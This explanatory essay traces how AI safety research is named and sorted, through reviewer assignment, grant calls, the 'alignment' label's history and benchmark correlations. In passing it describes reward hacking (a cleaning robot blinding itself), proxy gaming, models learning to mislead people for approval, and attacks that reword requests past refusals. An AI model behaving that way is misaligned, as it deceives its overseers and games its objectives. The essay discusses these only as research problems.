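# Names for safety research in machine learning academia: ML safety, alignment, trustworthy ML, responsible AI and AI security

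## What an umbrella label does in machine learning research

Machine learning programs get their behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules. Researchers at universities, companies and non-profit institutes who try to keep such programs from doing harm present their work to colleagues, conferences and funders under several names. Each of these is an umbrella label, a name that groups many research topics so that people can recognize, review and fund them together. "Cancer research" is another umbrella label, used by both cell biologists and statisticians even though they use almost none of the same methods.

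The main labels for safety work are these five:

- *ML safety* is safety research stated as problems for machine learning, such as robustness, monitoring and alignment.
- *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, though some writers use it for any tuning to human preferences.
- *Trustworthy ML* is research on a list of properties, usually robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability, that should justify relying on a model.
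- *Responsible AI* is research and practice on how organizations build and use AI with regard to fairness, accountability and effects on society.
- *AI security* means protecting AI systems against adversaries and, in recent government use, protecting the public against serious misuse of AI.

People also use the wider term *AI safety* for research on preventing harm from AI systems, but they disagree over whether it covers all harms or mainly catastrophic ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, called the term a fuzzy catch-all in an overview written in December 2021 or later. The overview also listed other names for the field, including beneficial, friendly and ethical AI.

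### Labels, topics and communities

Four research communities work under these names. The safety community formed around the worry that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and it centres on companies such as Anthropic and non-profits such as Redwood Research. A researcher who signs as Sam wrote a guide for newcomers that lists the community's main meeting places as an online forum, a preprint server, private chat groups and informal events, but includes no academic conference. The guide still lists the FTX Future Fund, which closed in November 2022, as a funder.

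The fairness community studies bias, accountability and transparency in automated systems. Its best-known venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Its organizers accepted 325 of 985 submissions, on topics ranging from law and policy to system development (FAccT, 2026).

The robustness community studies models that generally work well but fail under deliberate attack or changed conditions. Its standard cases include adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and models used in settings unlike those they were trained in.

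Computer security is older than modern machine learning. Its researchers study how attackers break into software, networks and hardware, and they usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They have their own conferences, such as USENIX Security.

The label, topic and community of a piece of research are easy to confuse. The label is the word used in a title, workshop name or funding call. The topic is what the paper investigates, and the community is the set of people who read, cite and review one another. CSET's method separates the three fairly well. Its analysts grouped publications by their citation links, searched the groups for work on robustness, interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and reward learning (having a model learn what its objective should be), and treated what they found as AI safety. A paper on adversarial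 examples could therefore be counted as AI safety even if its authors had never used that term.

Conversely, one community can use several labels. The programme chairs of FAccT describe their field as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". Two communities can also share a topic. Sam thought that a lot of the technical work around FAccT dealt with alignment, but that the people doing it were a different group from the safety researchers and had somewhat tense relations with them.

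Any claim about what a label achieves has to separate the label's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Suppose a workshop changes its name from "AI safety" to "trustworthy ML" and receives twice as many papers. The new name may have caused the increase, but if the organizers also widened the list of topics and invited speakers from another community, the count alone isn't enough to determine which change was responsible.

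### What people say a label means, and how they use it

People do not always use a label the way they define it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow two terms for this from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The *manifest* concept is the one people think they are applying when they use a word, and the *operative* concept is the one that determines how they apply it in particular cases. For example, a hiring committee may advertise a post in "machine learning" and sincerely define that as any study of learning from data (the manifest concept), but then shortlist only people who work on neural networks (the operative concept).

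Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply this to AI safety. Many researchers in the field, they think, would agree that a project belongs to it just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By that definition work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy is plainly AI safety research. Yet people in the field often treat such work as marginal to it or outside it, so the operative concept is narrower than the manifest one. (Whether the narrow use is a mistake is a separate dispute.)

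Uses of a label can differ in more than breadth. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, has a code of ethics in its handbook for authors and reviewers, with separate entries for safety, security, discrimination, and bias and fairness. The edition for NeurIPS (2026) puts misuse of a technology to injure people under "safety" and serious accidents in deployment under "security". Many engineers would do the reverse. Finding out what a label covers at an institution therefore requires looking at how the institution sorts actual cases, since its definitions may be a poor guide.

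Harding and Kirk-Giannini also explain why such boundaries are worth arguing about. A discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and which of them the public treats as experts. These effects grow once conferences and funding bodies build the boundaries into their procedures. They take this claim, which is about academic disciplines in general, from sociology. In machine learning, the relevant procedures are conference review and grant review.

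### Why conferences matter more than journals

In most sciences, researchers publish their major results in journals. In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) cite a German Research Foundation report that found computer science is the only field where conference papers play the central role. They give three reasons for this: companies can survey a year's main results in a few days at a conference, researchers get quick feedback and meet collaborators there, and fixed deadlines make the wait for a decision predictable. However, these deadlines leave no room for the long, detailed review that a good journal can provide.

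A paper at a leading conference is a complete article, typically nine pages plus an appendix of any length, and careers depend on publishing there. Tapolcai and colleagues note that a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel needs a first-author paper at a top-ranked conference before defending a thesis. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts top conferences but not journals in its formal membership criteria. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the present conference system cannot last. They describe acceptance as the community's recognition of a piece of research and report immense pressure on doctoral students to obtain it.

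Who reviews a paper matters a good deal, because most submissions to NeurIPS are rejected. The main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them (24.5%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

### How a submission reaches its reviewers

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and nobody can match that many people to that many papers by hand. Software does most of it, usually on OpenReview, a web platform that holds the submissions along with a profile of each reviewer. The central quantity is the *similarity score*, which *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) defines as a number that captures a reviewer's expertise for a given submission. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, set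 out the standard procedure. Write S(p, r) for the score of paper p with reviewer r, and let x(p, r) be 1 if r gets p and 0 if not. The program then chooses the assignment that makes

Σ S(p, r) · x(p, r)

as large as possible over all pairs, on condition that every paper gets its full number of reviewers and no reviewer gets more than the maximum load. Some conferences now add randomness, so that authors and reviewers who have made a secret deal cannot count on being matched.

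Three ingredients can go into the score.

The first is text similarity, which a language model measures by comparing the submission with the reviewer's past papers. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) warns that the comparison may pick up irrelevant features, such as notation or the phrasing of a section on social impact, and that reviewers' publication records often are incomplete or don't match their current interests.

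Subject areas are the second way to match papers with reviewers. The author selects a category from the conference's list, reviewers select theirs, and the organizers can turn the overlap into a score. OpenReview's guide *How to Make Assignments using Subject Areas* warns that reviewers may select an area they would like to review in but haven't published in. Authors usually also add their own keywords.

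Finally, reviewers bid on submissions. They look through them, mostly at titles and abstracts, and mark the ones they want or do not want to review. They are likely to see an author's choice of label at this stage.

NeurIPS organizers have changed how they match papers to reviewers several times. In 2014, when the conference was still called NIPS, half of the matching score came from subject areas and half from text similarity, according to an organizer's account, *paper allocation for nips* (2014). The organizers then multiplied this score by 2.25 for an eager bid and by 0.44 for an unwilling one. By 2024 the score no longer included subject areas. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that NeurIPS 2024 added the bid to the text similarity, and that some reviewers received papers with which they had no measured similarity because they had bid "Very High". In 2025, after evidence that some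 reviewers were abusing bids, NeurIPS relied less on them and more on OpenReview's matching.

AAAI, another large AI conference, by contrast used subject areas in the second of its two review phases in 2026. Cui and colleagues noticed that text similarity did not fully capture a paper's subject area, so they used a content score made up of 0.7 times the text similarity plus 0.3 times a subject-area score. For a reviewer whose text similarity with a paper is 0.6, the content score is 0.72 if the subject-area score is 1 and 0.42 if it is 0. AAAI then raised the content score to a power that depended on the reviewer's bid: 1 for no bid, 0.25 for an eager bid and 20 for an unwilling one. An eager bid raises the two values to 0.92 and 0.81, which removes most of the difference. An unwilling bid reduces even 0.72 to about 0.001, which in effect rules the reviewer out. In practice, more than half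 of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid in the first phase received only papers they had bid on.

Conferences also restrict who can join the reviewer pool. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked its 2026 reviewers to have published at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author in a related venue. Its fifteen examples of such venues include neither FAccT nor any computer security conference, although ICML says the list is not exhaustive.

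Area chairs are senior researchers who rank above the reviewers and each oversee a batch of papers. At NeurIPS they recommend reviewers, lead the discussion, write a summary judgement called a meta-review and recommend acceptance or rejection. In 2026 the conference aimed to give each area chair papers from a single subject area where possible. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) also announced forums in which area chairs would define the core standards of their subcommunities. The category an author selects may therefore affect whose standards the paper has to meet, even at a conference where the category does not count towards reviewers' similarity scores.

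### How a grant solicitation works

A funder announces money through a *solicitation*, a published call for proposals. It typically describes a problem, lists the topics the funder wants and sometimes those it will not fund, and sets the eligibility rules, award sizes, deadline and review criteria. A proposal outside this scope can be rejected before any outside expert reads it. At the US National Science Foundation, for example, programme officers, the staff scientists who run each funding programme, can return it without review.

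The same officers choose the review panel. They look at the submitted proposals, recruit researchers who know the topics, and leave out anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author of an applicant. The panel discusses and rates the proposals to advise the programme officer, who makes a recommendation to a more senior official for the final decision. Private foundations often have no panel, and their own staff decide after consulting a few outside experts.

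Labels come into play earlier in grant funding than at a conference. An author who submits to NeurIPS picks a subject area from a long menu, and nearly any machine learning paper fits somewhere. A funder writes the scope of a grant before seeing any proposals, so applicants can only decide whether to describe their work in those terms.

### An invented test paper

Applying each label to the same example makes them easier to compare. In a hypothetical paper, researchers test a chat model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The model refuses most of the requests when they are worded plainly, fewer when an adversary rewords them to get past the refusals, and fewest when they are in a minority dialect.

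A security researcher would see the dialect result as a convenient route for an attack, while a fairness researcher would see that the model protects speakers of that dialect less well than it protects everyone else. The authors could write five different titles and abstracts for the same results, and their choice may affect where they can publish the paper or find funding for it.

| Label | Why the paper could go under it |
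|---|---|
| ML safety | A safeguard in a learned model fails under hostile inputs, which is a robustness problem. |
| Alignment | The developer intended the model to refuse, and it does not reliably do so. |
| Trustworthy ML | The paper tests two properties on the usual list, robustness and fairness, in the same model. |
| Responsible AI | A company has released a product that protects one group of speakers less well than others. |
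| AI security | An adversary defeats a protection and obtains help with something harmful. |

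## "AI safety" and "ML safety"

In the mid-2010s, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine pursuing a badly specified goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It proposed describing the risk as a set of practical problems with the methods that machine learning researchers were already using. Its six authors were themselves machine learning researchers, working at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

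"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper treats "AI safety" as the name the public often used for reducing the risk of such accidents. Its five problems differ in where the fault arises, and it illustrates each with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do |
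|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw out a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage during learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
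| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use harsh factory-floor cleaning materials in an office |

The side-effects problem shows how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a vague worry into a technical question that researchers can work on without having an opinion about superintelligence. A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else it should leave alone. The designer might instead penalize change in general, by subtracting from the robot's reward an amount that grows with the distance d(s, s₀) between the current state of the office, s, and its initial state, s₀. The robot would then have a reason to prevent every change, including those that other people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if the robot had stayed passive, so that changes that would have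 happened anyway don't count against it. But "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

Distributional shift, in which a model is trained on data from one distribution and then used on data from another, was closer to existing research. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and can detect when it is performing badly. They suggested a trial project to build a speech recognizer whose confidence estimates stay accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions get worse.

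"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguished its work from two other areas of research. The first was the work of what it called the futurist community, which included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies very advanced AI. The paper described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own and as having had little to do with modern machine learning so far. The second area covered privacy, fairness, security and misuse, which the paper listed separately as related problems, though it called research on them urgent. Concerns about the far future were still a reason to do the paper's proposed work, which it expected to help with both short-term and long-term risks, but none of the proposed experiments depended on those concerns.

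### The four problems of 2021

Two of the six authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini in drawing up a new list. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined ML safety as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". (A long-tail risk comes from events that are individually rare.) They named four problems:

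- *Robustness* is the ability to withstand adversaries and unusual events. A self-driving car has to cope with stop signs that are tilted, half hidden, or held upside down by a traffic officer.
- *Monitoring* means finding hazards in a system. It includes calibration, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which a model predicts a 70% chance of rain, and the search for backdoors, such as a face recognition system that admits anyone who wears a certain piece of jewelry.
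- *Alignment* means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- *Systemic safety* is the use of machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, for example by detecting cyberattacks or by improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on.

Alignment is only one part of ML safety in this scheme, although some researchers later preferred it as the name for work on catastrophic risk. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the scheme as wider in scope than the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. Its anomaly detectors are meant to flag malicious users as well as malfunctions, so it also covers misuse, which the 2016 paper kept separate.

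Hendrycks and colleagues justified the research with reasons an engineer could accept. They cited a claim in a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. They argued that older methods for software safety may not carry over, because a learned model's behaviour comes from inscrutable weights and nobody can make it error-free with a few short patches. They also expected competition to tempt companies into cutting corners, and gave Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent. Finally, they hoped that people would come to take safety for granted in machine learning, as they do when they ask for a bridge, which would leave little need for the label "ML safety".

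Hendrycks and colleagues used machine learning vocabulary to connect reward hacking, which they call proxy gaming, to existing research. Suppose a developer can't write down what makes an outcome good, so they train a neural network to score outcomes and then train a second system to get the highest score it can. The second system is rewarded for finding outcomes that the scoring network wrongly rates highly, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. The worry about powerful agents exploiting their instructions then becomes a case of adversarial robustness, for which researchers already had attacks, defences and benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues treated deception similarly. A system trained to win human approval may learn to mislead people if that wins approval, and better monitoring could help to catch it.

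### What "ML" gained and what it left out

The main gain was that people who disagreed about the far future could work on the same problems and check one another's results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the 2016 list with helping to set the field's early technical agenda. It is harder to say whether the wording itself drew in machine learning researchers, because neither list came with a measurement of that and any later growth in the field had other possible causes, above all the rapid progress of the models.

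One drawback of the name "ML safety" is that it restricts the methods. An argument about whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power and a plan to license large training runs may both reduce harm from AI, but neither is machine learning research. Another drawback is that the name narrows the topics. Hendrycks and colleagues said they strongly supported research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but left these out of their review of related agendas "for purposes of scope".

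The boundary is less firm than it looks, because authors can often describe a fairness problem as a robustness problem. The dialect result in the invented test paper falls outside the four problems if its authors present it as a matter of fairness. If they describe the dialect as an input unlike most of the training data, it is a robustness result and falls inside. (Fairness does appear once within the scheme, in a list of values that a model might learn.)

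Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the machine learning approach also assumes future models will be similar to today's. If they are not similar enough, experiments on today's models will not reduce the risk from them. The assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others. For instance, a method for overseeing a model that only writes text may not work on a different kind of model.

### Should the label cover every harm?

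Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to reverse most of these exclusions. They start from the wide definition of AI safety, as whatever aims to reduce harm from AI, and claim that researchers in practice prioritise catastrophic risks from future systems. They conclude that the wider concept would serve better than the narrower one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the objection that the definition covers everything by pointing out that much research on the ethics of AI has other aims, such as determining who has the legitimate authority to use these systems, seeking justice for people they have already harmed, or finding new ways for AI to help people flourish. The definition therefore does exclude some work, but it depends on what a project *aims* at. Nearly any author can add a sincere sentence about reducing harm to an introduction, so the definition gives little help to a reviewer or funder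 who has to sort a pile of papers.

For the claim about practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on how people and organizations describe the field. The Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilization as its main reason for existing. A 2024 study of the community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes its members as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. These descriptions are good evidence about the safety community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite the definition of ML safety by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is weaker evidence. They read "long-tail risks" in it as roughly a synonym for catastrophic risks, but Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples of the long tail include odd stop signs, which can cause crashes that kill a few people at a time.

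People outside that community often use the label more broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at CSET needed a definition to count safety papers automatically, and chose research focused on making AI systems do what they are intended to do, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. ETO includes undesired bias, because the designer of a credit-scoring system presumably doesn't intend it to discriminate illegally. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes research agendas, so both lists of problems probably wouldn't count as safety research. The claim about practice holds for the community that formed around catastrophic risk, but not for everyone who uses the label.

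To decide which concept would be better to have, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask whether each one explains what unites the research that everyone already regards as central, and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

They have a strong case on the first. Work on adversarial robustness or interpretability concerns present models as much as future ones, and most of it doesn't depend on the kind of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A concept that covered only catastrophes would separate studies that belong together. It would also encourage gatekeeping, in which two teams run similar experiments and only the team that mentions future systems gets to call its paper safety research.

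On the second purpose, they compare imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm of any kind from AI, while another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. They conclude that the unrestricted community would reduce harm more effectively, but this nearly follows from how they describe it. If a community can rank every project correctly, restricting which harms it considers can only make its choices worse. Real funders and students can't evaluate every project, and they use labels partly to decide where to look.

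The main objection to the wide label is that it no longer helps people find neglected work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 papers a year fit the wide definition and 30 of them study how to stop a capable system from deceiving its overseers. The label would give almost no help to a donor who wants to support those 30 because few other people do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a related worry, that work on catastrophic risks would get less priority. They say this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not be. Their answer is about how to rank projects that people have already found, whereas the objection is about finding them.

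A narrower label inside the wide one could solve the problem, and some researchers already say "existential safety" for this reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, but a subfield need not be a separate discipline. A specialist in one rare tumour still belongs to cancer research and can still find the relevant papers. So the objection succeeds against a wide label used alone but is much weaker against a wide label with specific ones beneath it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical proposals fit this arrangement: they want work on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to accept safety proposals that do not mention catastrophe.

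### Safety engineering and "concept creep"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, while Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, ask how its meaning has changed. Fearnley and Habli take the term *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional and repeated aggression by a more powerful child. The word later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act.

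Fearnley and Habli measure any widening against safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as acceptable depends on the industry and the use. Engineers traditionally focused on direct physical damage and serious psychological injury.

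They find that the concept of safety in AI has expanded in both directions. Horizontally, it now covers existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discrimination in hiring. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Vertically, it now includes effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as those of chatbots that users come to depend on.

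Safety engineering originally treated neither catastrophe nor bias as a central concern, so it doesn't support people who regard catastrophe as the core of AI safety and bias as a later addition. The argument that existential risk is a new *kind* of harm is only partly convincing. Human extinction is surely still harm to human health, on the largest scale. Fearnley and Habli are more convincing when they point to the loss of human agency, since a society could lose control of its future without anyone being injured.

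It is less clear that "safety" underwent concept creep as "bullying" did. Fearnley and Habli support their account with definitions and policy documents that they selected, and do not count how people used the term from year to year. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the engineers who verify aircraft systems as a neighbouring community that had not focused much on modern machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Some of the apparent creep may instead have arisen because two communities already used the word for different things and later came into contact.

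Fearnley and Habli expect the broad meaning of "safety" to help with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" can refer to many harms, a developer has to specify which ones the argument covers and for whom. They also report complaints that the term has become too broad to use. The philosopher John Tasioulas said the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept no longer guides anyone's work.

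### The case for dropping the word

Some researchers whose main concern is extinction have a different complaint about "safety" and would rather drop the word. They say it covers only part of their goal, which is for AI to make the long-term future go well. A machine that does nothing useful is perfectly safe, and so is a world that has used permanent surveillance to prevent anyone from building advanced AI, but these researchers want neither. They fear that the word leads colleagues to work on the easy problem of building something harmless and neglect the hard problem of building something both powerful and harmless. They also dislike its association with people who refuse all risks, however large the benefits.

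The examples show that safety and a good future don't always go together. It is much less certain that the word "safety" has misled many researchers, since the evidence is mostly people's impressions of conversations. Others in the same community think newcomers more often misunderstand "safety" as being about self-driving cars that don't crash. Those newcomers are at least already thinking about systems that cause unintended harm, and one can present an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of that. "Making the future go well" gives them no such starting point, because almost every AI researcher believes they are already doing it.

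### When a more capable model is also a safer one

None of these definitions clearly settles whether work contributes to safety if it makes a model more reliable only by making it more capable. Suppose researchers replace the chat model in the invented test paper with a larger one, trained in the same way on more text. The larger model understands the minority dialect better, so it recognizes and refuses more of the harmful requests.

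A paper that reduces a risk by using a larger model counts as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, provided it was meant to reduce harm. A safety engineer would judge the system rather than the paper, and would agree that this risk had fallen but ask whether the larger model brings new ones. ETO's staff would probably not count the paper, because they exclude general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. They are also more doubtful about articles that present benchmark gains as critical evidence of their value. Hendrycks and colleagues chose problems where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or that seemed likely to get harder for other reasons, so a problem that goes away when the model gets larger is a poor fit for their list.

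*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), again with Hendrycks as a co-author, made this measurable. Ren and colleagues condensed each model's results on benchmarks of general ability into a single capabilities score, C. For a given safety benchmark with results S, they then computed the correlation between C and S across models. A correlation near 1 means that the benchmark mostly ranks models by how capable they are, so a developer could climb the ranking without doing any safety research. A correlation near 0 means that the benchmark measures something else, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure. They also compared the safety results with the amount of computation that went into each model.

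About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability or computation closely. The pattern by topic was as follows:

| Correlation with capability | Topics |
|---|---|
| High | Alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness, static adversarial robustness |
| Relatively low | Bias, dynamic adversarial robustness, calibration |
| Negative | Sycophancy, weaponization risk |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word for a different danger, that companies might talk about catastrophic risks while resisting effective regulation. The label can therefore be misused whether it is defined broadly or narrowly.

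The table complicates the case for reserving the label for catastrophic risk. Alignment and scalable oversight are central to the safety community, but their benchmarks tended to reward general capability. Bias benchmarks measured something more distinct from capability, though the same community often treats bias as marginal. If safety research means work that ordinary progress won't do anyway, then in 2024 a bias benchmark could have a stronger claim to the label than an alignment benchmark.

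These correlations describe the models and benchmarks of the time, and one of them seems to have reversed within three years. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues cited evidence that language models produced more misconceptions as they got larger, but in 2024 truthfulness was among the topics that rose with capability. The two findings may rest on different tests, but they show why a topic can't be permanently classed as safety or capability. A correlation across models also doesn't establish the cause. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case some of the association reflects real safety work.

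Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research and that empirical measurement should replace it. Their data do not establish this, because a benchmark can measure alignment poorly even if the theory behind the concept is sound.

Some people in the safety community draw an even broader conclusion about the labels. The forum essay *What just happened?* claims that no widespread definition of "alignment research", let alone of "AI safety", still makes the work robustly good for the world. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle that claim, because it is about consequences, but they do suggest a more modest test for the dialect paper. The paper could compare its larger model with other models that have about the same capabilities score. If the larger model refuses no more of the dialect requests than the others do, the improvement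 is what we would expect from capability alone. If it refuses clearly more, there is something left for safety research to explain.

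## "Alignment"

Language researchers used "alignment" as a technical term before it was associated with safety. They align a Chinese sentence with its English translation by working out which words correspond. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still mentions this task, but mostly uses the word for making a model's outputs match human expectations. That newer meaning grew out of the safety community, which at first used the word when discussing a machine's objective.

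### From human values to good outcomes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote about "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. (Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it.) AI researchers had usually taken a machine's objective as given and tried to make it better at achieving that objective. Russell argued that this can do harm when the objective leaves something out. Suppose an outcome depends on n variables and the objective includes only k of them. The best-scoring solution will often set the other n − k variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

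In a 2015 answer for the online magazine Edge, Russell suggested that machines could learn human values by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Value alignment covered ordinary machines from the start. Russell thought that misaligned machines more capable than humans might end the species, but he called household robots and self-driving cars a much more immediate reason for the research.

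In 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reported a grant of over $5.5 million for Russell's new centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Value alignment was one of the centre's main objectives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI widened the term in *AI alignment* (2015, last updated January 2017), defining it as the whole research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. He included even the debate over how fast an AI might gain new abilities, and treated Russell's value alignment problem as the main subproblem. He compared alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, and thought the rival name "the control problem" sounded like wrestling with a rocket that already pointed the wrong way. He disliked "AI safety" because it made good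 outcomes sound like an extra, and wrote that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down.

### Christiano's narrower definition

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, wanted a term for one part of this topic. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Under Christiano's definition, A is aligned if it is trying to do what H wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned. Teaching A more about H's taste in fruit would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned A would, however, consider whether to ask H first, given how unsure it is and how annoying the question would be. Christiano also left out the problem of working out which goals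 are right, and any method that merely contains an AI with different goals, such as running it in a secure box. He thought the problems he left out were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques.

He conceded that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what a machine learning system is trying to do, even when its training objective is known. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. "What H wants" is even harder to define.

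Christiano had previously called the problem "AI control" and changed the name after others objected to "control". By December 2021 he was using the more specific "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). But his note about research funding, *AI alignment topics*, used the broader wording "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". He therefore used "alignment" in a narrower sense when defining a problem and a broader one when inviting applications.

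The term "alignment" spread within the safety community in 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter with the word in its name and the Alignment Forum opened. Late that year, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) reported that there was no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some acceptance. Russell himself returned to the term "control".

### How the word reached language models

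GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave ordinary machine learning researchers a reason to use the word "alignment". As David Krueger (2026) explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, GPT-3 only predicted the next piece of text, so it did not reliably follow instructions. It would translate "apple" into French if the user first typed a short list of other fruits with their translations, because the French word was the natural continuation. It already had the ability, but a developer had to train it to act as if it wanted to do what people asked.

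The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, present it in three steps:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers from best to worst, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these rankings.
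3. The developer uses reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at DeepMind had described a similar use of reward models in 2018 under the name "agent alignment", so others probably adopted the word along with the technique. Krueger says that AI researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want, which is different from getting them to *want* to do it. A model can fail to do what we want because it doesn't know how.

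### Was "alignment" a rebranding?

Safety researchers disagree about why their community came to prefer "alignment". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), Krueger, who was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, argues that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by broadening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. This succeeded to the point that the term no longer identified the people who had adopted it. Some members of the community conclude that they had to rebrand as "alignment" because "AI safety" had been diluted. Others reply that there was no rebranding, because "alignment" meant existential safety from the beginning.

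The early record doesn't support the idea that "alignment" began as a rebranding of "AI safety". Russell wrote about value alignment before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016. Yudkowsky objected to "AI safety" because it made safety sound separable from engineering, not because too many people were using it. Christiano switched to "alignment" from "control", not from "safety".

The rebranding account works better as an explanation of why an existing word became popular. Krueger quotes his 2021 doctoral thesis, in which he wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. This is testimony from the time, but from only one person, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed labels for this reason.

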